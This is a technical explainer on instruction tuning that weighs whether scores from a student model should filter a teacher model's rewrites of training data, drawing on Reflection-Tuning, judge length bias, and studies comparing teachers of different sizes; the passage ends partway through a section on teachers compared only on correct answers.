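# Should a student model filter its teacher's rewrites of instruction data?

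## Instruction tuning and who decides what a model learns from

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a large language model, a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An earlier stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of general text to produce a base model that continues documents well but often fails to do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on examples. Each example pairs an instruction, such as a request to summarise a letter in two sentences, with a response that a good assistant might give, and training makes such responses more probable. The general term for training on worked examples is supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

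People wrote many of the early examples used for instruction tuning. Today a stronger language model usually writes new examples or rewrites older ones, and a weaker model trains on whatever the stronger model produces. Some researchers have instead used scores computed with the weaker model to choose which rewrites to use. Judging whether this helps requires a few concepts, starting with the quantity that training lowers.

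### Loss and perplexity

Write $x$ for an instruction and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ for a response of $n$ tokens. At each position the model, with parameters $\theta$, takes in the instruction and the response so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L_\theta(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

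*Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides by the length in this way. Other papers sum over the tokens instead. The average is safer for comparing texts, since a sum grows with every token and would make a long response look difficult merely for being long. The loss is also called surprisal, and its exponential is the perplexity.

Suppose the instruction is "Describe cats in three words" and the response is "Cats sleep everywhere", where each word is one token. The model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so the loss is their average, 1.386, and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same loss and perplexity. The word "everywhere" accounts for half of the summed loss. If training then raises all three probabilities to 0.8, the loss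 falls to 0.223 and the perplexity to 1.25.

In fine-tuning, the loss usually covers only the response. In its preview of a textbook chapter on instruction tuning, the publisher Manning describes the objective as the pretraining objective with the user's prompt masked out. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains the reason for masking with an example that has 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. Without masking, about 95% of the loss terms would come from the prompt, and the model would mostly learn to reproduce what users type.

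Before any training, the same formula can also measure how predictable a text is to a particular model. This takes a single pass over the text, and even a small model can score a response it could never have written.

### Teachers and students

The stronger model that writes or rewrites the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on the data is the student. Developers use a teacher partly because it costs less than hiring people. Instructions cover so many fields that good answers require domain experts, as *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) points out. Models have also become capable enough to do the work. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of model training, places the turning point at GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to generate training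 data or supervise its production. Lambert says machine-written text has now largely replaced human-written text in instruction data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Leading laboratories still value human judgements of which of two answers is better, and benchmarks still need people to establish the right answers.

The collections have grown accordingly. In *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert compares Stanford's Alpaca dataset of 2023, which has 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, with OpenThoughts 3 of 2025, which has 1.2 million prompts and roughly 10 billion tokens. A dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3 is too large for people to write by hand.

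Practitioners call this way of training distillation. The older, technical meaning of the word is training a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over next tokens. Matching the distribution over whole responses would require a sum over every possible response, which is intractable, so the usual shortcut is to replace the distribution with a single high-probability response $\hat{u}$ from the teacher. The objective becomes $-\log p_\theta(\hat{u} \mid x)$, which is the fine-tuning loss again, apart from the division by length. Training on a teacher's text is therefore ordinary SFT, and the loss has no term for who wrote the response or whether it suits the student.

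The standard procedure also leaves the student out of the choice of training data. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy used in distillation, keeps the prompts of an existing dataset, replaces the answers with the teacher's, and runs this generation step once per dataset. Students of every size then train on the same text. This reuse saves a good deal of computing, which is a good reason to leave the student out. By contrast, Li and colleagues concede that their method requires fresh scores for each new student.

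### Producing text and choosing text

Lambert's lecture lists six jobs that models do in a modern data pipeline. Three involve producing text, by writing new prompts, modifying old ones or answering them. The others are comparing, filtering and verifying answers, which all involve evaluating text. One model can do all six jobs, or they can be split between different models.

Li and colleagues call a pipeline "teacher-dominating" when the teacher both generates and selects the data. They apply the term to nearly all earlier work, including DEITA, a 2023 method in which ChatGPT diversifies the data and then selects from it. In their own method, the teacher still writes the data, but scores computed with the student determine which data to keep.

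A third model can also choose which answers the student trains on. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had one teacher, Gemma-2-9b-it, write five answers to each instruction. A reward model, trained to rate answers, then picked the best and the worst. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 13.9% on two benchmarks after training on the best answers, 12.0% after training on the worst, and 13.8% after training on ordinary samples with no selection. Picking the best answers therefore gained almost nothing over not selecting, although picking the worst did lower the student's scores. The experiment used only one teacher and one reward model, but a second student showed much the same pattern, with a slightly larger gain from the best answers.

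The roles can also be reversed. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text it is trained on, and the teacher grades it. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the student writes ten candidate responses to each selected prompt, and a teacher corrects the wrong ones to make new training targets.

| Arrangement | Who writes the text | Who chooses or grades | Example |
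|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher does both | Teacher | Teacher, or no one if every revision goes in | DEITA |
| Teacher writes, student chooses | Teacher | Scores computed with the student | Li and colleagues |
| Teacher writes, third model chooses | Teacher | A separate reward model | Xu and colleagues |
| Student writes, teacher grades | Student | Teacher | On-policy distillation |

The dispute concerns the first two rows. Given an original example $(x_0, y_0)$ and a teacher's revision of it, $(x_1, y_1)$, should a statistic computed from the student's probabilities decide which of the two goes into the training set? The main alternative is unfiltered revision, which always takes $(x_1, y_1)$.

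Li and colleagues give two reasons for having the student filter its teacher's rewrites. First, the teacher's output is partly random and sometimes worse than the data it replaces, so it needs checking. Second, a separate judge's preferences may not match what the student needs, because even a judge with the same architecture as the student has different weights after training as a judge. Xu and colleagues compare this kind of mismatch to giving a primary school child a fine university textbook, which may be of little use to the child.

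The obvious objection to student selection is that a predictable response can be false. Suppose a student completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" at probability 0.5 and "Canberra" at 0.3. The false answer has a loss of 0.69 and the true one 1.20, so a rule that favours low loss keeps the mistake. Favouring high loss would keep "Canberra", but also gibberish. More elaborate scores, such as instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares a response's perplexity with and without its instruction, use the same probabilities and have some version of this problem. The problem also invites comparison with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

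Filtering by low perplexity alone also has a practical problem. Li and colleagues measured the responses in the Alpaca dataset with Llama-2-7B, the base model for their smaller students. Given the instruction, average perplexity was 49.2 for the original responses and 2.9 for the teacher's unfiltered revisions. Some of that drop probably comes from length, since the revisions average 377 tokens and the originals 66, and later tokens have more context. Whatever the cause, the filter would probably reject few of these revisions, so using it would differ little from not filtering.

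### Model judges and win rates

To find out which training set is better, researchers train a model on each and compare the models' answers. Open-ended instructions have no answer key, so researchers usually have a strong model do the comparison. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish this practice and described its main weaknesses. These include position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and verbosity bias, a tendency to favor longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate.

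Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate two models' answers to 218 test instructions from 1 to 10, twice, with the order swapped. A model wins a comparison if it scores higher in both orders, or higher in one and level in the other. One win and one loss make a tie. To get what they call a win rate, they subtract losses from wins, divide by the number of comparisons, and add one, so parity is 1 and the maximum is 2. Their model trained on selected data scored 1.56, with 150 wins, 40 ties and 28 losses, against a model trained on the original WizardLM data, another machine-written instruction set.

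AlpacaEval, the most common public benchmark in this literature, reports a win rate as an ordinary percentage. The model under test and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a judge estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* originally took its baseline answers from Davinci003, an early OpenAI model. The later version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. GPT-4 has a win rate of 95.3% on the first version and 23.6% on the second, so scores from the two are not comparable.

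The leaderboard carries its own caution that the judges may favor longer outputs, and the effect is large. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise or to be detailed. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% in the first case and 64.3% in the second. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

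$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\big(\Delta_{\text{len}} / \sigma\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the baseline, $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ the difference in length between their answers, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the verdict would have been for answers of equal length. The range for the same model shrinks to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with rankings from human votes rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is incomplete, since in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

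The problem persists in newer judges, but it is less uniform. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons, and 57% when they held every summary to a fixed length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the unpadded one.

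Soumik also found almost no position bias, whereas Zarei and colleagues saw verdicts flip with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs. The designs differ enough to explain much of this gap. Soumik's position test used identical answers and allowed a tie, while the flips occurred when judges had to pick the better of two very similar summaries. Two models trained on overlapping data will often give similar answers, so the swapped orders and the ties in Li and colleagues' protocol are well worth including.

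People also prefer longer answers, which makes it harder to call the same preference in judges a bias. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad et al., 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on the same pairs. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and humans was 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and it disappeared when the lengths differed by less than a quarter.

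This matters for rewritten data because Li and colleagues prompt their teacher to make answers "as detailed as possible" and prompt their GPT-4 judge to rate level of detail, among other things. On the original leaderboard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on plain Alpaca data scores 26.5%, with an average answer length of 396. When trained on unfiltered revisions of the same data, the model scores 77.0%, with an average length of 1,397. Length alone cannot explain these scores, because LIMA 7B, a model trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, averages 1,624 and scores only 41.3%. But the figures don't show how much of the 50-point gain comes from better content.

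The comparison between unfiltered revision and student selection is more reliable. With selection, average answer length falls from 1,397 to 1,353 for the Alpaca model and rises from 1,494 to 1,583 for the WizardLM model. These differences of 3% and 6% are well within the range where Mikhailov and colleagues' judges favored longer answers no more than people did.

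## How a teacher model rewrites an instruction dataset

Li and colleagues gave their teacher model two datasets to revise, Alpaca and WizardLM, both of which language models had written. The datasets are based on a 2022 procedure in which GPT-3 produced its own training data, and they inherited many of its faults.

### From Self-Instruct to WizardLM

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the handwritten set and two that the model had produced earlier, and had it write more. GPT-3 then wrote an answer to each new instruction, along with an input if the task needed one. For classification tasks, they had it choose a label first and then write an input to fit, because when it wrote the input first, it tended to write inputs that fit only one label, such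 as mostly correct sentences for a grammar-checking task.

Fixed rules then removed instructions that overlapped heavily with one already in the pool, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and examples that gave different answers to the same input. That left 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, with answers averaging 18.9 words.

None of these rules could check whether an answer was right. When one author reviewed 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, about a point below an OpenAI model trained with human-written answers. The original GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should, so examples in the right format could help it a lot even if their answers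 were wrong. Wang and colleagues defend their flawed examples on much the same grounds.

In Self-Instruct, the teacher and the student were the same model. Stanford's Alpaca instead used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as the teacher and Meta's Llama as the student. The teacher wrote 52,002 examples using the same general method as Self-Instruct. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) lists the dataset's known faults, including invented facts, wrong answers, empty outputs and requests for images that a text model cannot draw.

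WizardLM put Alpaca's instructions through four rounds of rewriting. In each round, ChatGPT rewrote every instruction using one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts deepened the instruction, and the sixth broadened the range of topics. ChatGPT also wrote the answers. This produced 250,000 instructions, and Li and colleagues used a version with 70,000 of them. The instructions in that version had therefore already been revised several times, but no one had revised the answers.

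### Criticism and revision

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection-Tuning*, the predecessor of the 2024 paper on student selection, had ChatGPT revise both. In the instruction step, the teacher criticises an example and writes a new instruction with a draft answer. In the answer step, it criticises the draft and writes a better answer. If $g$ is the teacher and $(x_0, y_0)$ the original example, the procedure is

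$$(z,\, x_1,\, y') \sim g(\cdot \mid x_0, y_0, c_{\text{ins}}), \qquad (z',\, y_1) \sim g(\cdot \mid x_1, y', c_{\text{res}})$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the teacher's criticisms, $y'$ is the draft answer, and $c_{\text{ins}}$ and $c_{\text{res}}$ are fixed lists of criteria. The list for instructions covers the complexity of the topic, the detail and knowledge an answer requires, ambiguity, and whether the task involves reasoning. The list for answers covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Li and colleagues fixed the criteria because models used as judges often give verdicts that vary too little. In each step the teacher writes its criticism and then its revision in one continuous passage, so the criticism can guide the revision. The student trains only on $(x_1, y_1)$.

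The answer step includes nothing from the original pair, so the teacher has no original to compare against if it misread the task or introduced an error in the instruction step.

Li and colleagues printed the full prompts in the 2024 paper. The prompt for rewriting instructions describes the teacher as a "picky" assistant and opens with the question "Why this instruction is not good?" The teacher must then explain why the answer is not good either, and why "this bad instruction leads to a bad answer". Next it writes an instruction that is "complex and difficult to answer directly" and an answer that is "as detailed as possible". The prompt for the answer step has the teacher explain why the answer is not good, then write a better one, again in as much detail as possible.

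These prompts give the teacher no way to report that an example is fine, so it rewrites good answers along with bad ones. One pair in the 2024 paper asks for the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday" and gives the answer "Declarative sentence." That answer is correct and complete, but the prompts still require the teacher to find something wrong with it, replace the question with a harder one and answer the new question at length. Li and colleagues present the pair as one that needs improving because the answer gives too little information to work out the question, but this is true of most good short answers.

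### Longer and more predictable data

Li and colleagues compared the two datasets before and after unfiltered revision, again using Llama-2-7B to compute the perplexities. Similarity here is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the instruction and the response, and it is high when the two are about the same thing.

| Average | Alpaca, original | Alpaca, revised | WizardLM, original | WizardLM, revised |
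|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction length (tokens) | 20.7 | 37.9 | 123.0 | 66.9 |
| Response length (tokens) | 65.5 | 377.2 | 348.5 | 518.7 |
| Perplexity of instruction | 34.3 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Perplexity of response alone | 82.6 | 4.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 |
| Perplexity of response given instruction | 49.2 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Instruction–response similarity | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| IFD | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

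The fall from 49.2 to 2.9 probably overstates how much the typical response changed, because a few extreme values can dominate an average of perplexities. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 1 in 900, that answer has a perplexity of 900. If 95 out of 100 responses had a perplexity of 5 and the other five had 900, the average would be 49.75. Alpaca contains many answers that are only a few words long, and a teacher that writes in as much detail as possible replaces nearly all of them.

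Length explains less of the change in WizardLM, where responses grew by only about half but their perplexity given the instruction fell from 7.5 to 2.5. A change of author can't explain the drop, since ChatGPT wrote both versions. My best guess is that it comes from the style the prompts call for, a full and orderly explanation, which is easy for a base model to continue.

Li and colleagues take the higher IFD as a sign that the instructions became harder, but longer responses could also raise it. Suppose an instruction lowers the loss on each of the first 20 tokens of a response by 1 and has no effect after that, because the earlier part of the response then predicts the next token better than the instruction does. The IFD is $e^{-20/66}$, or 0.74, for a response of 66 tokens and $e^{-20/377}$, or 0.95, for a response of 377 tokens, although the instruction is no harder. The actual rise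 for Alpaca, from 0.72 to 0.83, is smaller, so it is not good evidence that the instructions became harder.

### How much of the gain is length or style

The two models behind the rise from 26.5% to 77.0% on the original AlpacaEval differ in their base model as well as their data. The leaderboard's Alpaca model uses the first Llama, and the one trained on revised data uses Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues provide a fairer baseline by training Llama-2-7B on the original Alpaca data. This baseline scores 2.74% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 5.93% for the model trained on revised data. The older Alpaca model scores 2.59%, so changing the base model makes very little difference on this benchmark.

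The gain looks much smaller on the second version of the benchmark, even allowing for the lower scores. The odds of winning rise about ninefold on the first version and only a little more than double on the second. One reason may be the length of the baseline's answers. The revised model's answers have an average length of 1,397, compared with 307 for Davinci003, the baseline on the first version, and 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline on the second. A judge that favors longer answers would therefore help the revised model on the first version and hurt it on the second. The two versions also use different judges, so this comparison is only suggestive.

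Zhao and colleagues tested length more directly. They trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, unrewritten. Its answers were three times as long as those of the model trained on all of Alpaca, but its win rate was only slightly higher, at 3.16% compared with 2.74%. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites of those 1,000 responses raised the win rate to 6.00%, with slightly shorter answers. Most of the gain from rewriting must therefore come from something other than length.

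Style is a good candidate for explaining why rewriting helps. Zhao and colleagues' prompt is nearly the same as the one in Li and colleagues' answer step, including the "picky" assistant and the question about why the answer is not good. But Zhao and colleagues ask for a better answer "while preserving the same content", and suggest changes such as adding bullet points or adjusting the level of detail. They also leave the instruction unchanged. Training on 1,000 of these lighter edits gave a win rate of 6.00%, and training on 52,002 full revisions gave 5.93%. If the teacher did preserve the content, better presentation alone can achieve about as much on this benchmark as rewriting everything. But the teacher may have added content, since adjusting the level of detail leaves plenty of room for it.

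The lighter edits also helped other students. Mistral-7B rose from 7.13% to 11.74% and Llama-2-13B from 4.80% to 8.44%. Their answers also grew by 25% and 49%, so length may explain more of the gain.

Asking a weak model for longer answers does little to raise its win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told the leaderboard's Alpaca model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose only from 2.6% to 2.9%. The prompt may not have made the answers longer, since Zhao and colleagues found no prompt that controlled the length of their Llama-2-7B models' answers. They instead prevented the model trained on all of Alpaca from ending an answer before 150 tokens. Both of their judges, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. This is a fairly weak test of whether the judges favor longer answers, however, because text that a model produces after it would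 normally have stopped is likely to be poor.

Unfiltered revision made answers much more appealing to judges, but it barely changed scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't use a judge. Li and colleagues reported an average over four such benchmarks of 50.2 for the Alpaca model and 56.2 after revision. Zhao and colleagues' Llama 2 model, trained on the original data, averaged 55.0, so most of that improvement came from the newer base model. Nearly all of the remaining 1.2 points came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With 13-billion-parameter students, the average fell slightly after revision, from 59.2 to 58.9, as TruthfulQA scores rose and scores on the other three benchmarks fell.

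Most of the improvement seems to come from revising the answers. In the 2024 paper, Li and colleagues compared models trained on different versions of WizardLM with one fixed opponent, their model trained on student-selected data. On their scale, 1 means the two models are equal. The opponent scored 1.560 against the model trained on the original data, 1.546 against the one trained on revised instructions, and only 1.087 against the one trained on revised answers. A larger test with 1,030 instructions gave almost the same figures. Revising instructions might help Alpaca more, since its instructions are simpler and, unlike WizardLM's, had not already been through four rounds of rewriting.

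### How revisions go wrong

When the teacher revises an instruction, the new version can move away from the original's meaning, which is called semantic drift. The prompt for this step makes drift more likely because it asks for a new instruction that is "relevant but independent to the original". Drift need not harm a single example, since a different question with a good answer is still useful for training. But the dataset as a whole can lose variety if the teacher keeps replacing unusual requests with the kind of question it tends to write.

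The table gives some reason to worry about this. Alpaca's instructions became much more predictable to the student, with perplexity falling from 34.3 to 13.6, although the prompt calls for complex and difficult ones. WizardLM's instructions lost nearly half their length. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the method adapts to its data, expanding simple instructions and tightening elaborate ones. But the teacher may just as well have dropped conditions that WizardLM's four rounds of rewriting had added. The similarity scores can't show which happened, because they compare each new answer with its new instruction, not the new instruction with the old one, so a revision could abandon the original task entirely and still score well.

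Drift in an answer is more serious because it trains the student to do something other than what the instruction requires. For example, an instruction to give a one-word label conflicts with a teacher prompt that requires as much detail as possible.

Longer answers also leave more room for factual errors. If each sentence independently has a 2% chance of being false, a three-sentence answer has a 6% chance of containing at least one error. Lengthening it to 17 sentences, about the same proportional increase as in the revised Alpaca responses, raises that chance to 29%. The teacher must consider accuracy, but it can check an answer only against its own knowledge. Today's teachers make fewer mistakes than the ChatGPT of 2023, but a stronger teacher given the same prompts would still have to find fault with every example.

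Some original responses seem harder to improve than others. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 longest WizardLM responses, the win rate rose only from 4.09% to 5.12%, a much smaller gain than on Alpaca. They suspect that the teacher had trouble understanding responses thousands of tokens long.

Li and colleagues do not count the revisions that are worse than the examples they replace, so how often this happens remains uncertain.

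Better prompts could prevent some of these faults without involving the student. They could tell the teacher to leave the instruction alone and preserve the content of the answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' version, or allow it to change nothing. Li and colleagues instead kept the demanding prompts and used the student's scores to choose between the original and the revision. This can prevent a bad rewrite from replacing a good original, but when the original answer is wrong and the revision has drifted, neither is a good example for the student.

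## Whether stronger teachers produce better training data

Developers usually pick the strongest model available to rewrite their instruction data. Meta, for example, tuned its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest model in the Llama 3.1 family. Choosing the strongest model seems sensible because a model that gives better answers should also write better training examples. Three studies have tested this assumption by changing only the model that answers the questions.

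### Larger and smaller models from the same family

Xu and colleagues had 19 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, answer the same 100,000 instructions. They then trained five small base models on each set of answers. In a separate comparison, they tested GPT-4 as a twentieth teacher. A student's score is the average of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. The table gives the scores for three of the teachers and for the best teacher for each student.

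| Student | Gemma-2-9b-it | Gemma-2-27b-it | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Best of the 19 teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 | Gemma-2-9b-it, 5.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.7 | Gemma-2-2b-it, 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 14.9 | 18.8 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 19.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 | 9.1 | 10.4 | Gemma-2-9b-it, 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 | 12.1 | 15.0 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 15.0 |

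Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for four of the five students. Xu and colleagues call this kind of result the Larger Models' Paradox and found other examples in the Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families.

Some of the gaps between teachers are small enough to be chance. When Xu and colleagues trained the Minitron student on four random samples of 80,000 instructions, its score ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, a spread of 0.9 points. The gap between the two Gemma teachers is larger than this for three students, at 1.4 to 1.7 points, but not for Qwen2-1.5B or Gemma-2-2B. The gap between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teachers is at most 0.8 points for all five students. The larger Llama model therefore gives students little or no advantage despite being nearly six times the size, but gaps this small are weak evidence that it teaches worse.

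Despite the paradox, larger teachers are sometimes better. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the best teacher in its family for four of the five students. Gemma-2-27b-it moved slightly ahead of Gemma-2-9b-it when the student was a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct easily beat both. A teacher's family often matters more than its size. The Minitron student, for example, scored 10.5 with Gemma-2-2b-it as its teacher and only 7.7 with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

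GPT-4 came last of seven teachers on a second set of 100,000 instructions. The Minitron student scored 5.7 with GPT-4's answers and 16.2 with those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers were shorter and that the judges therefore rated them lower. But GPT-4 also came last on the length-controlled win rate, with 6.6% against 9.5% for the next teacher up, so the judges' preference for longer answers is probably only part of the reason. Short answers may also be less useful to train on. The comparison used only one student, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

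### Adjusting reward for compatibility

Xu and colleagues wanted a way to rank teachers without training a student on each one. A reward model is the obvious tool, but the average reward of the answers rose with the size of the teacher in nearly every family, so it could not explain why some larger teachers did worse. They put the difference down to compatibility, which they measure by the student's loss on the teacher's answers before training. Their Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) is

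$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta\, L_\theta(D)}$$

where $r(D)$ is the average reward of the answers in dataset $D$, $L_\theta(D)$ is the student's average loss on them, and $\beta$, which they set to 3, controls the penalty for a high loss. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and a stronger teacher's have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7. Their CARs are 4.0 and 3.5, so the weaker teacher ranks higher.

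The formula is somewhat arbitrary because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. If the reward were negative, a higher loss would raise the CAR.

To test it, Xu and colleagues compared the ranking of teachers by CAR with the ranking by students' actual scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between teacher $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of teachers. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. CAR averaged 0.889 over the five students, but the best reward model averaged 0.871 by itself. With 19 teachers, this improvement reduces the sum of squared differences from about 148 to 127, roughly the effect of moving one teacher from five places out of position to two. Most of the improvement comes from one student, Qwen2.5-3B. With a weaker reward model, CAR did no better than the reward alone,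 averaging 0.798 against 0.804.

This result supports pipelines that leave the student out, because a good reward model predicts most of the ranking and the student's loss adds very little. The choice of reward model matters a lot, though, since another one averaged only 0.566. Part of the high correlation may also come from overlap between the two measures, because reward models predict which answers evaluators will prefer, and a GPT judge decides which students' answers are better.

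### Eleven teachers and five students in mathematics

Judging mathematics depends little on taste, since a final answer is either right or wrong. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 problems and write out their reasoning at length. They trained five base models on each teacher's solutions, for 55 pairings, and repeated the procedure with three sets of solutions per teacher. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with the teacher's own accuracy in the second column.

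| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
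| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 24.4 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 23.7 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 91.1, but Qwen-2.5-3B reaches only 29.6 after training on its solutions. The same student reaches 34.2 after training on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, which scores 82.5. On average, the rank correlation with students' accuracy is 0.23 for a teacher's accuracy and 0.01 for its size.

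Still, DeepSeek-R1 is among the best teachers for two of the students, within 0.3 points of the best result for Qwen-3-14B and within 0.1 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. LLaMA-3.1-8B is one of the weakest students in the table, so the idea that strong teachers suit strong students doesn't explain both results.

Most of the variation in Yang and colleagues' table seems to be between solutions that are good or bad for small models in general, and the match with a particular student matters less. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that the right teacher depends heavily on the student. But Qwen-3-4B-Thinking comes within 0.9 points of the best teacher for every student, so a developer who used it for all five would lose very little. Yang and colleagues cite it as an example of an ineffective teacher for the largest student, yet it scores 76.8 there, compared with 77.4 for the best teacher. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus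 is the worst teacher for all five students, and the two GPT-OSS models are the next worst for four of them.

The GPT-OSS models offer a clue to why some solutions are hard to learn from. Yang and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as fast-paced and unusually phrased. For example, the Qwen-2.5-7B student assigned a probability of about 1 in 44,000 to the word "trick" in the fragment "Check no extra trick". Brief reasoning is fine when the teacher only needs to solve the problem, but a small model may need the intermediate steps.

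The ranking at the top of the second column is not very reliable. Yang and colleagues cut off answers at 32,768 tokens, and they suspect this is why the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scores no higher than the 30-billion one. But *OpenThoughts* (2025) also found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. Using QwQ-32B instead of DeepSeek-R1 improved the student's average accuracy by 1.9% on code and 2.6% on mathematics, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 9%, 8% and 23% higher on three benchmarks. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pretraining, where enlarging a teacher or training it for longer can make the student worse.

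### Teachers compared only on correct answers

A teacher with a lower score could still have made fewer or less harmful mistakes on the training problems. Hu, Xiao and colleagues controlled for this in *The Strongest Teacher Is Not Always the Best Teacher* (2026). They had nine teachers, including GPT-5-chat, answer the training questions in three mathematics datasets, and kept only the questions that all nine answered correctly. They then trained students with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on each teacher's answers to those questions.

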